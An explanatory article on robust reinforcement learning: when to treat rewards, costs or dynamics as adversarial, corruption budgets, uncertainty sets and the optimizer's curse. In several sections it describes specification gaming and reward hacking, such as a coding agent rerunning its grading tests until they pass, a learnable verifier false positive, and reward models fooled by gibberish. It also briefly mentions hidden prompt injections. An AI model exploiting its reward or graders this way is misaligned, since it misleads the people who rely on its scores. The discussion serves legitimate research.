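# Deciding which parts of an AI objective to treat as adversarial

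## What does it mean to treat part of an objective as adversarial?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to score higher next time. Engineers use it for robots and game-playing programs, and since 2022 they have used it at scale on large language models.

The objective in such training includes a score, sometimes limits that the system has to keep to, and an environment that responds to what the system does. The designer has only an estimate of each part, and any of the estimates can be wrong. Treating a part as adversarial means planning as if an opponent had picked the errors in its estimate to do as much harm as possible, and looking for behaviour that works well even then. If the errors might instead fall at random, regardless of the system's behaviour,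 it makes sense to aim for good results on average.

The adversary is usually a mathematical device for getting guarantees that don't depend on luck, though real opponents sometimes exist. "Adversarial" can also be a fair description of a system with no enemies, because a search for high scores also finds the places where the score is wrong.

### The parts of the decision problem

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by its states, its actions, a reward r for each step, and a table P, called the dynamics or transition function, that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its return R(π, P) is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If r and P are right, the designer only has to find the policy with the highest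 return. A constrained problem adds a cost that must stay below a limit while the policy maximizes return.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The dynamics only append the token to the text, which involves no uncertainty, so a designer who trains a model on single answers has no dynamics to distrust. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this single-response training with agent tasks, in which tool results and user messages arrive between actions. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), the agent works with a code interpreter, a web browser and human users, and its actions can change database entries. Tools can fail and users can mislead the agent, so the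 designer needs some model of how often and how badly this happens.

The designer wants to train on the true reward, but nobody can compute it directly, so training uses a measurable stand-in, the proxy reward. Yang and colleagues sort proxies by where they come from. These include learned models fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, verifiers that check a mathematical answer against the known result or run code through its tests, and language models acting as judges. An agent's reward may also combine several terms. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum in which verified task completion is the main term, with further terms for things like style and the use of particular tools. A designer could reasonably trust only some of those terms.

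For costs, a good example is Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, labels for helpfulness train a reward model r, and separate labels for harmfulness train a cost model c. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the core of the problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

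The designer chooses the threshold d in advance, perhaps unwisely, whereas the cost model measures harm and can make errors. The limit applies only to the average cost, so individual answers may exceed it. In practice, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the training algorithm includes the constraint in the score and maximises r − λ(c − d), adjusting the weight λ during training. If the cost model underestimates an answer's harm by one unit, that answer's score rises by λ.

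The feedback, meaning whatever the learning algorithm observes, is also separate from the other parts of the objective. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that never sees a numerical reward, only human comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped. The true reward does not change, and the paper judges the learner by it. This differs from a setting in which the payoff itself has changed, though people describe both as an adversarial reward.

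### Random, adversarial and in between

The definitions are easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with no states at all. In each of T rounds the learner picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and suffers a loss (a reward with the sign reversed). Usually it sees the loss of the chosen arm and no other. Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, give the two standard models. In the stochastic model, the loss of arm i in round t is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution ρ:

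$$g_{t,i} \sim \rho_i \quad \text{independently in every round } t.$$

The distribution is unknown, but it does not react to the learner. In the adversarial model there is no distribution. The losses may be any sequence at all within known bounds:

$$g_{t,i} \in [0, G], \quad \text{otherwise arbitrary}.$$

The adversary may know the learner's algorithm. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) distinguishes oblivious adversaries, who fix the whole sequence regardless of the learner's choices, from adaptive ones, who respond to those choices.

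Random losses are a special case of arbitrary ones, so a guarantee against an adversary covers the random case too. It may seem, then, that the careful designer should always assume the adversary. The trouble is that a guarantee for every possible sequence has to be a weaker guarantee, and the usual way to measure how much weaker is regret. Writing I for the arm the learner picked in round t,

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t,I_t} \; - \; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t,i}.$$

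Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single arm in hindsight. If the learner lost 420 over 1,000 rounds and the best arm would have lost 400, the regret is 20, or 0.02 per round. With a good algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a problem with constraints, the learner is compared with the best policy that satisfies them.

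Most real data sit somewhere between these models. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, proposed a way to say how far between. Nature first draws an honest random reward for every arm, and then an adversary may alter it. The corruption budget C caps the sum, over all rounds, of the largest alteration in each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left| r^t(a) - r_S^t(a) \right| \le C,$$

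where the reward with the subscript S is the honest draw and the other is what the learner receives. Suppose a website shows 10,000 advertisements and a bot falsifies the click record on 50 of those occasions. Each falsification changes a reward by at most 1, so C is at most 50. With C = 0 the problem is purely stochastic, and as C approaches T it becomes fully adversarial. Malice is optional. One of the examples Lykouris and colleagues give is a restaurant that gets worse for a while because of building work next door. Ni and Lai use the same idea for human feedback, where C is simply the number of comparison labels that the adversary may flip.

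A budget works well for rare faults but badly for a fault that occurs in only one place but in every episode, because the total then grows with the number of episodes. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) therefore replaces the budget with a few marked steps in each episode at which the dynamics may be arbitrarily adversarial. One such step could be the passage through a vulnerable router in a network.

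An uncertainty set is another kind of compromise. Here the unknown quantity doesn't change from round to round. It has one value, and the designer can only say roughly where that value lies. From past data the designer computes an estimate P̂ of the dynamics and then admits everything close to it:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{ P : |P(s,a,s') - \hat{P}(s,a,s')| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } s, a, s' \}.$$

This box is the simplest example in Grand-Clément's notes, and a good deal hangs on the shape and size of the set. The designer then solves the max-min problem

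$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P),$$

that is, finds the policy whose worst return over the set is highest. One can read this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, often called "Nature", replies with the most damaging P in the set. If the true dynamics do lie in the set, the policy earns at least the max-min value. A set of rewards, or of reward and dynamics pairs, works in the same way. Constraints can have worst cases as well. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) looks for the best worst-case reward among policies that meet every constraint under worst-case dynamics, and the dynamics that hurt the reward most need not be the ones that strain a constraint most.

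Some parts of an objective can be treated as adversarial and others not. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) combines adversarial losses, random costs and fixed but unknown dynamics in one problem. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) lets the losses vary arbitrarily and applies a corruption budget only to the constraints. It separates the two because an earlier algorithm measured the instability of losses and constraints with one shared number, so its guarantees became vacuous whenever the losses were adversarial, even if the constraints were perfectly steady.

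### Four plans and a cost limit

The choice of which parts of an objective to treat as adversarial can make a large difference. Suppose a designer must choose one of four plans, and the cost must not exceed 5. Each plan has a nominal reward and cost, which hold if the estimates are right, and a worst reward and cost within the range the designer considers possible.

| Plan | Nominal reward | Worst reward | Nominal cost | Worst cost |
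|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the designer trusts all the estimates. Every plan costs 2, so every plan is allowed, and A wins with a reward of 10.

If the designer distrusts the reward but not the cost, all four plans are still allowed. Their worst-case rewards are 2, 7, 5 and 1, so the designer chooses B.

If the designer instead distrusts the cost but not the reward, she rules out A and B because their cost could reach 6. She then chooses D over C because D has a nominal reward of 9, compared with 6 for C.

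A designer who distrusts both parts again rules out A and B, but now chooses between C and D by their worst-case rewards. C guarantees 5 and D only 1, so the designer picks C, which has the lowest nominal reward of the four plans.

So each of the four attitudes selects a different plan. D is the best choice for someone who worries only about cost and the worst for someone who worries only about reward, which means that adding caution about one part can undo a choice that caution about another part recommended. (The designer must pick one plan outright. If lotteries were allowed and the limit applied to expected cost, a coin toss between B and C would have a worst expected cost of exactly 5 and a worst expected reward of 6, and would beat C. Stradi and colleagues note that the best strategy in a constrained bandit may indeed have to randomise.)

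The max-min rule makes no use of how likely the worst case is. Suppose the designer trusts the costs, and the reward takes its worst value with probability p and its nominal value otherwise. Plan A then earns 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p on average, and plan B earns 8(1 − p) + 7p = 8 − p. A is ahead as long as

$$10 - 8p > 8 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 2/7 \approx 0.29.$$

Plans C and D are never the best choice, because C is always 2 below B and D is always 1 below A. When p is 0.1, plan A averages 9.2 and plan B averages 7.9. A max-min designer still picks B, giving up 1.3 on average for protection against an event that happens one time in ten. Whether that is foolish depends on whether the one-in-ten estimate is credible.

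### Two ways to get it wrong

One mistake is to treat an adversarial component as random. In the example, a designer who believes p is 0.1 picks A and expects 9.2. If something reliably pushes the reward to its worst value, A yields only 2, while B would have yielded 7.

A small amount of corruption can make learning algorithms fail in the same way. Lykouris and colleagues describe a standard method for stochastic bandits that tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward falls clearly behind. An adversary can get the best arm dropped by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional only to the logarithm of T, the total number of rounds. The algorithm never tries that arm again, so its regret grows in proportion to T. This attack is easy to carry out in online advertising, where a bot can repeatedly make searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement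 and never click on it, until the advertisement looks worthless.

The opposite mistake is to call a component adversarial when it is random. In the bandit case, an algorithm built for adversaries isn't fooled by the bot, but it also can't take advantage of data that are mostly well behaved. Its regret typically grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, while the regret of a good stochastic algorithm on random data grows like the logarithm of T. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 against about 14, before constants. The system doesn't visibly fail, but it does worse than it could have. In the four-plan example, the loss is the 1.3 that B gives up.

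With those numbers, wrongly choosing A lowers the result by 5, and wrongly choosing B lowers it by 1.3. B therefore gives the better average result once the chance that the reward is adversarial passes 1.3/6.3, or about 21 per cent.

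## When does an ordinary error behave like an adversary?

A designer can use the 21 per cent threshold only if they can estimate how likely the reward is to be adversarial, which depends on where the reward's errors come from.

Sometimes there is a real opponent, such as a user who wants an answer the system is supposed to refuse, a rater with a stake in one of the products being compared, or someone who hides instructions in a web page for AI agents that read it. Opponents can study a defence and change their approach, so the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to the future. Each can usually affect only one component. The rater corrupts the feedback, and the person who hides instructions corrupts what the agent sees after it acts, which is part of the dynamics.

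A learner's search for high scores can do the same damage as an opponent, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the result specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat-racing agent from 2016 that circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. The agent lost every race but scored about 20 per cent higher than a winning strategy would have. The flaw in the scoring was unintentional, and the agent could find it without any notion of cheating.

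The remaining reason for a worst-case model is plain ignorance. A designer may have a best estimate and no idea how the errors around it are distributed. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, suggests asking how wrong the estimates could be before an option misses a required level:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{estimated value} - \text{required value}}{\text{error scale}}.$$

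Suppose option X has an estimated value of 10 and an error scale of 4, while Y has an estimate of 8 and a scale of 1. If the designer needs at least 7, X can tolerate an error of 0.75 times its scale and Y an error equal to its full scale, so Y is safer. If she needs 9, only X has a high enough estimate. She plans for the worst case here because she doesn't know how likely different errors are. Wind doesn't depend on whether a plan is vulnerable to it, so a designer who records it for long enough can stop planning for the worst. More ordinary data helps much less against an opponent or a search, because both seek out cases the data missed.

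### Choosing the best of a hundred

The effect of search is easy to calculate. Suppose a designer has 100 options, all with a true value of zero. She scores each one once, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, and takes the option with the highest score. Every score is correct on average, but the winning score is not. If F(v) is the probability that a single score falls below v, the probability that all 100 do is F(v)¹⁰⁰. At v = 2.5, F is 0.9938 and its hundredth power is about 0.54, so the top score exceeds 2.5 nearly half the time. With f for the density of a single score, the average top score among n options is

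$$\int v \, n \, F(v)^{n-1} f(v) \, dv,$$

which comes to about 2.5 for 100 options. For three options it is 0.85, for ten 1.54 and for a thousand about 3.2.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Their theorem needs neither normal nor independent errors, only estimates that are right on average. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the one with the highest true value. Writing v for true values and v̂ for estimates,

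$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The first step holds because j is truly at least as good as i, and the second because i has the higher estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, since nobody picked j for its estimate. So the left-hand side, the amount by which i's estimate exceeds its true value, averages zero or more.

The curse is milder when the options differ in value. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the designer picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. (The original paper put the disappointment at 0.22, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a faulty simulation.) The curse is milder still when all the options share the same errors. A designer might have two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely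 to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the designer chooses an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always move together, they don't affect the ranking, so the figure falls to 50 per cent and the bias disappears.

Suppose the designer now scores each of the 100 options 25 times and averages the scores. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error falls from 1 to 1/√25 = 0.2, and the winner is overrated by about 0.5 instead of 2.5. But if the scorer makes the same error every time it scores a given option, averaging doesn't help, and the winner is still overrated by about 2.5. If half the variance comes from independent errors and half from fixed ones, 25 scorings reduce the overrating to about 1.8, and more scorings can't reduce it below 1.77.

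### Redrawn errors and repeatable ones

What matters, then, is whether the error is redrawn each time or whether the learner can find it and repeat it.

For a verifier, a random error is one that is independent of the output, given whether the output is truly correct. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the output. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average however the model words it, and a right answer earns 1. Training still pushes towards right answers. Now suppose instead that the verifier accepts exactly those wrong answers that end with a confident restatement of the question, and that 10 per cent of wrong answers do so when training starts. A test at that point would find the same error rate. But a model that picks up the habit gets full marks without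 solving anything. This is an exploitable false positive, a wrong acceptance that the system can learn to trigger. Plenty of systematic errors offer no such prize. A verifier that rejects every answer written as a fraction mostly teaches the model to write decimals. (Experiments that train language models on both kinds of faulty verifier come later.)

An error can also persist but be of little use to a learner. If a scorer tossed a coin once for each exact answer and reused the result, the model could benefit only by repeating a favored answer word for word, which would not help it on the next question. An error tied to a feature that different answers share does carry over to new questions.

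Search also makes a rare flaw matter more often. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a feature that earns it the top score regardless of quality. An output picked at random has the flaw 0.1 per cent of the time. The top-scoring output has it about 10 per cent of the time in a sample of 100, 63 per cent in a sample of 1,000, and almost always in a sample of 10,000. The 0.1 per cent error rate is correct only for outputs that were not selected by score. Training is worse than repeated sampling because rewarding the flaw makes it more common in the next batch.

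This is one way to understand Goodhart's law. As Everitt and colleagues state it, most measures of success stop being good measures when people use them as targets. For reinforcement learning, they prefer a softer version, in which the reward remains a good measure as long as the agent does not optimise it too hard. How much optimisation is too much depends partly on how common very large errors are (see the later discussion of how much of the reward to trust).

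Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution for the true values that the designer sets beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis in an article published a year after theirs. Suppose the true values of the 100 options vary with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. The winner's estimate then averages about 3.5, and the correct Bayesian discount cuts that to about 1.8, the winner's average true value. So selection still finds a better-than-average option, and the designer knows what to expect from it. Ben-Haim objects by asking where the distributions come from. This objection seems serious to me for systematic errors, because a uniform discount lowers the flawed winner and the accurately scored runner-up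 alike and leaves their order unchanged.

### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt and colleagues worked out what an agent can and cannot learn when the rewards it observes may be false. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They measure regret in true reward.

The paper's first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a state truly worth r is worth 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards over t steps, summed across the two, equal t. Over 100 steps, a policy that earns 80 in one world earns 20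 in the other. The paper's example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. The robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false and it should bake cakes, or whether the cake reading is the false one.

The theorem allows observed and true reward to be completely unrelated, so that result is unsurprising. Everitt and colleagues also prove a more worrying one. They limit the number of corrupt states and make the environment easy by letting the agent reach every state, stay in any of them, and find plenty with high true reward. Two corrupt states are still enough for near-maximal regret. Suppose 100 states might be corrupt, and the agent explores them all and settles in the one with the highest observed reward. It would get the same readings in a world where that state has a true reward of 0.01 and the state that looked worst has a true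 reward of 1. Only those two readings would be false, but the agent would lose 0.99 per step for ever. This happens even to a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats the readings only as evidence, because it can get a reading of a state only while it is in that state.

In a small simulation in the paper, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt (observed reward 1, true reward 0), one was a goal tile worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009, less than a tenth of what it would have earned by standing on an empty tile. It did no better with four goal tiles.

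Guarantees are possible again if the agent can check a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q states corrupt the readings taken in them, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at most two give wrong readings and the correct readings are a majority. Regret per step then shrinks to zero.

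Voting works only if the errors depend on where the robot makes its observations. If the evaluators are all wrong about showers, the robot gets the same wrong answer in every room, and voting can't correct it. Five language-model judges trained on the same preference data could share an error in this way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, but rejected this because all their motivating examples violate it. In those examples, the errors were confined to a few places but were enormous. They also proposed choosing at random among high-scoring states, and their justification bears on the worst-case model. Randomising would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random, but in the examples they are exactly the states the agent prefers.

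### Ability and incentive

Real training setups fall between these extremes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, offers a rough way to place them. It considers a main system, which acts in the world, and a helper model, which trains or checks the main system. It then gives subjective ratings of how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so.

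| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people to judge difficult work) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification (an imitator consults copies of itself, and training then distils the result) | High | Low | Medium |
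| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high wherever the helper supplies the training score, because training then rewards fooling the helper. Imitation rewards only matching the demonstrations, though it also limits performance to around human level. In amplification, the ability to fool the helper is high because the helper can identify its own weaknesses, but it has reason to avoid questions that would expose them. An auditing tool gives no training signal in principle, but a developer whose expensive model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again, and each retry is another chance to produce a model that passes without being any better.

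The table dates from March 2023 and has no row for verifiers, which Yang and colleagues count among today's sources of reward. By the table's logic, the incentive to exploit a verifier is high, but the ability to do so varies a lot. A program that compares a number with the known answer offers little to exploit, but a coding agent may be able to read the tests that will grade it, run them and revise its attempt until they pass. A rating of "medium" looks too low for an agent with that access.

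### Must safety properties hold against an adversary?

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that strong optimisation causes many of the same failures that intelligent attackers cause in cryptography. Unlike a bridge engineer, who needs to find one design that stands up, a cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack an opponent can think of. Somebody who writes an objective for a powerful optimiser is in a similar position, because choosing an objective amounts to claiming that nothing undesirable scores higher than the intended outcome. Arbital's example is a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Both do help with compression, but the AI could score far higher by building devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key, which makes the apparent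 noise trivially compressible.

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* agrees that an agent which cares only about a grader's output has a reason to look for errors that raise the grader's score, and it considers a grader without such errors extremely hard to build. But it calls robust grading unnecessary, because training on an imperfect score could produce an agent that cares about what the score was meant to measure. Similarly, a scale that reads too low is useful to someone who is paid for low readings, but not to someone who wants to lose weight.

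The two sides are partly talking about different searches. Training reinforces high-scoring behavior regardless of what the model cares about, so if the model stumbles on a flaw often enough, its initial good intentions may not last. The reply is stronger for flaws that training never reached. A system that acts on what it learned has no particular reason to go near them, while one that generates thousands of plans and carries out the highest-scoring will tend to find them. The dispute is therefore hard to settle without knowing how the finished system makes its decisions.

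A more practical reply is that a reward model only has to score accurately the outputs that the current system produces, and people can keep labelling new ones as training goes on. A fragile reward model would then need more labels but may still work. FAR.AI answers that a system may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. It points out that even reward models trained in repeated rounds gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to penalise the system for moving far from its starting point.

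FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary to play Go against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games, though its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go programs should be hard to exploit, since they are trained to withstand an opponent. The result is therefore good evidence that a highly skilled system can still have flaws that a modest search will find. It is weaker evidence about systems that aren't trained to look for flaws, because this adversary was rewarded only for beating KataGo.

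Making a system robust can also make it less accurate. FAR.AI cites an image classifier, among the best of 2022 at provably resisting small alterations, that got 84 per cent of ordinary images right, compared with 91 per cent for the best conventional system. Accepting that loss makes sense for a score under heavy optimisation, but less sense for the weather, which does not respond to anyone's plans. But a robot trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes about wind, so its designer may reasonably treat the wind as random and the errors in the wind model as adversarial.

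## How is an uncertainty set drawn, and how large should it be?

A designer who treats the errors in a wind model as adversarial must decide what the adversary controls (the gusts, for example, but not the robot's motors), how far each quantity can move from its estimate, and which quantities have to move together. The links between quantities can matter as much as the size of the set, and they largely determine whether a computer can find the max-min policy. The examples here are about dynamics; sets of possible rewards come afterwards.

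### One robust update

The standard method splits the problem into one small game per state. Write v(s) for the highest return the system can guarantee from state s, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Grand-Clément gives the robust Bellman equation as

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \right].$$

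The algorithm starts with any guess at v, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as its new guess, and repeats.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state leads either to a good state valued at 10 or to a bad one valued at 0. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and reaches the good state with an estimated probability of 0.7, give or take 0.2. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 and reaches it with an estimated probability of 0.5, give or take 0.05. Using these estimates, action 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 and action 2 is worth 6.5. The adversary lowers the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.45, which reduces the values to 5.5 and 6.05. The update therefore selects action 2 and sets the state's value to 6.05.

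The adversary chose the low end of each range only because the good state currently has the higher value. If a later sweep reversed the values, it would choose the high end. Each sweep over all the states multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ, so 50 sweeps with γ = 0.9 reduce it to about half a per cent of its starting size or less.

### Why independence makes the problem solvable

In that update, the adversary picked the worst probabilities for one state and ignored the other states. This is valid only if the uncertainty set also contains the combination of the choices made separately for each state. Researchers call such sets rectangular, because in a rectangle any permitted width can go with any permitted height.

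The strictest version is (s,a)-rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. An s-rectangular set requires independence only between states:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_{s}.$$

The box around P̂ in the first section is (s,a)-rectangular. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) uses an s-rectangular set that gives each state a budget κ. The adversary's departures from the estimates, summed over all actions in that state, can't exceed κ, so making one action much worse leaves less of the budget for the others.

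S-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets can give different results when one unknown affects two actions in opposite ways. Suppose action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, and p could be anything from 0 to 1. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose a different p for each action and make both fail. With an s-rectangular set, it can be required to use the same p for both, so the system can pick an action by tossing a fair coin and reach the good state half the time whatever p is. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to randomise, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular set always has a best policy that doesn't.

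Independence between states makes the adversary's problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which is easy to solve because a choice in one state doesn't restrict the choices in others. Once the designer has fixed a policy, the adversary also moves from state to state, and its action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities. In a rectangular set, the adversary can make this choice in each state without limiting its choices elsewhere.

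Without that independence, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town is a state, and the system gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities leading into each town must add up to 1, as must those leading out. It lowers the return by keeping the system away from home, and it can reach the lowest conceivable return only by sending the system through all the towns in turn. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a round trip exists. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating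 the worst case is also NP-hard in general.

A designer can also restrict the adversary through shared causes. In an r-rectangular set, every row of the transition table is a mixture of r factors:

$$P(s,a,s') = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i(s'), \qquad w^i \in \mathcal{W}^i.$$

The designer knows the weights u, and the adversary chooses the factors w. One factor might be a gust that can hit the robot in many places, so that a worse gust is worse in all of them. Grand-Clément shows that this link doesn't protect the designer if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The worst case is the same as if the adversary could choose each row of transition probabilities separately from those the factors allow, because a single choice of gust can blow the robot towards low-value states everywhere. The factors may still help by ruling out many rows. If the reward does depend on the next state,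 evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines a hybrid in which some states share factors and the rest are independent. According to Ho and colleagues, however, essentially only the two rectangular forms allow dynamic programming (solving state by state) whatever the rewards are.

### The price of treating one unknown as two

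Linking the uncertain values in different states helps the designer when the worst-case value differs between states. Suppose a robot has to drive up a ramp, which requires grip, and then slide a crate along the floor, which requires a lack of grip. If p is the probability of grip on the ramp and p′ is the probability of grip on the floor, the plan succeeds with probability p(1 − p′). The designer knows only that both p and p′ lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

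If the ramp and floor are the same material, then p = p′ and the chance of success is p(1 − p), which falls to 0.16 at either end of the range. A rectangular set keeps the same ranges but lets the adversary choose p and p′ separately. The adversary can then combine a slippery ramp with a sticky floor (p = 0.2 and p′ = 0.8), even though the two can't occur together, and the worst case drops to 0.04.

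| Range for p and p′ | Worst case, same number | Worst case, separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the designer also has a fallback plan that works exactly 10 per cent of the time, she switches to it once the range extends more than 0.18 either side of 0.5 with separate numbers, or 0.39 with a shared number. I find this calculation more useful than trying to settle on one correct radius, because she may not know whether 0.25 or 0.3 is right and may not need to. This is Ben-Haim's question of how wrong the estimates can be before the choice fails.

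In larger problems, there are many more combinations in which many errors are large at once. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball, which limits all the errors jointly, with the smallest box around it. The ball fills 52 per cent of the box in three dimensions but only 0.25 per cent in ten. The rest of the box is mostly corners, where these combinations lie. Volume exaggerates the difference in worst-case loss, though. If a policy's loss is the sum of ten errors, the worst corner of the box is about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as bad as the worst point of the ball, while the box has about 400 times the ball's volume.

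Filling in the gap between two candidates can also lower the guaranteed return. Suppose the system faces the earlier choice between two actions, which succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p, every second step with a discount of 0.9. If the designer knows that p is either exactly 0 or 1, the system can toss a coin for its first choice, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on, for a guaranteed return of 4.29. If the set includes everything between 0 and 1, the adversary picks p = 0.5, the system has nothing to learn, and the guarantee falls to 2.37. The theory of s-rectangular sets usually assumes that they are filled in like this.

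### Limiting how much goes wrong at once

In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget of uncertainty, which allows any quantity to take its worst value but limits how many can do so at once. Suppose a plan's estimated value of 20 is the sum of ten contributions, each of which could be up to 1 too high. The plan's worst-case value is 10 if all ten can be too high, but 17 if at most three can. In general, with a budget of Γ (a whole number, for simplicity), the designer subtracts the Γ largest possible errors from the estimate.

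The guarantee is certain as long as no more than Γ quantities go bad. It can also hold with high probability when more of them do. If the n errors are independent and each is as likely to help as to hurt, the chance of falling below the budgeted worst case is at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2 / 2n}.$$

For 100 quantities and a budget of 30, the formula gives a risk of 1.1 per cent. The designer can therefore ignore most of the full worst case at very little risk, provided the errors are independent. The formula is useless if a learner finds one flaw shared by all 100 quantities, because the learner then moves them all at once.

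In a sequential problem, the budget can limit how many times the dynamics depart from the estimate during one run. Suppose a robot takes 20 steps. The estimated chance of a fatal fall is 1 per cent at each step, and the worst case is 20 per cent. The robot survives with probability 0.82 under the estimate, and 0.01 if every step has the worst-case risk. If at most two steps can have that risk, it survives with probability at least 0.53.

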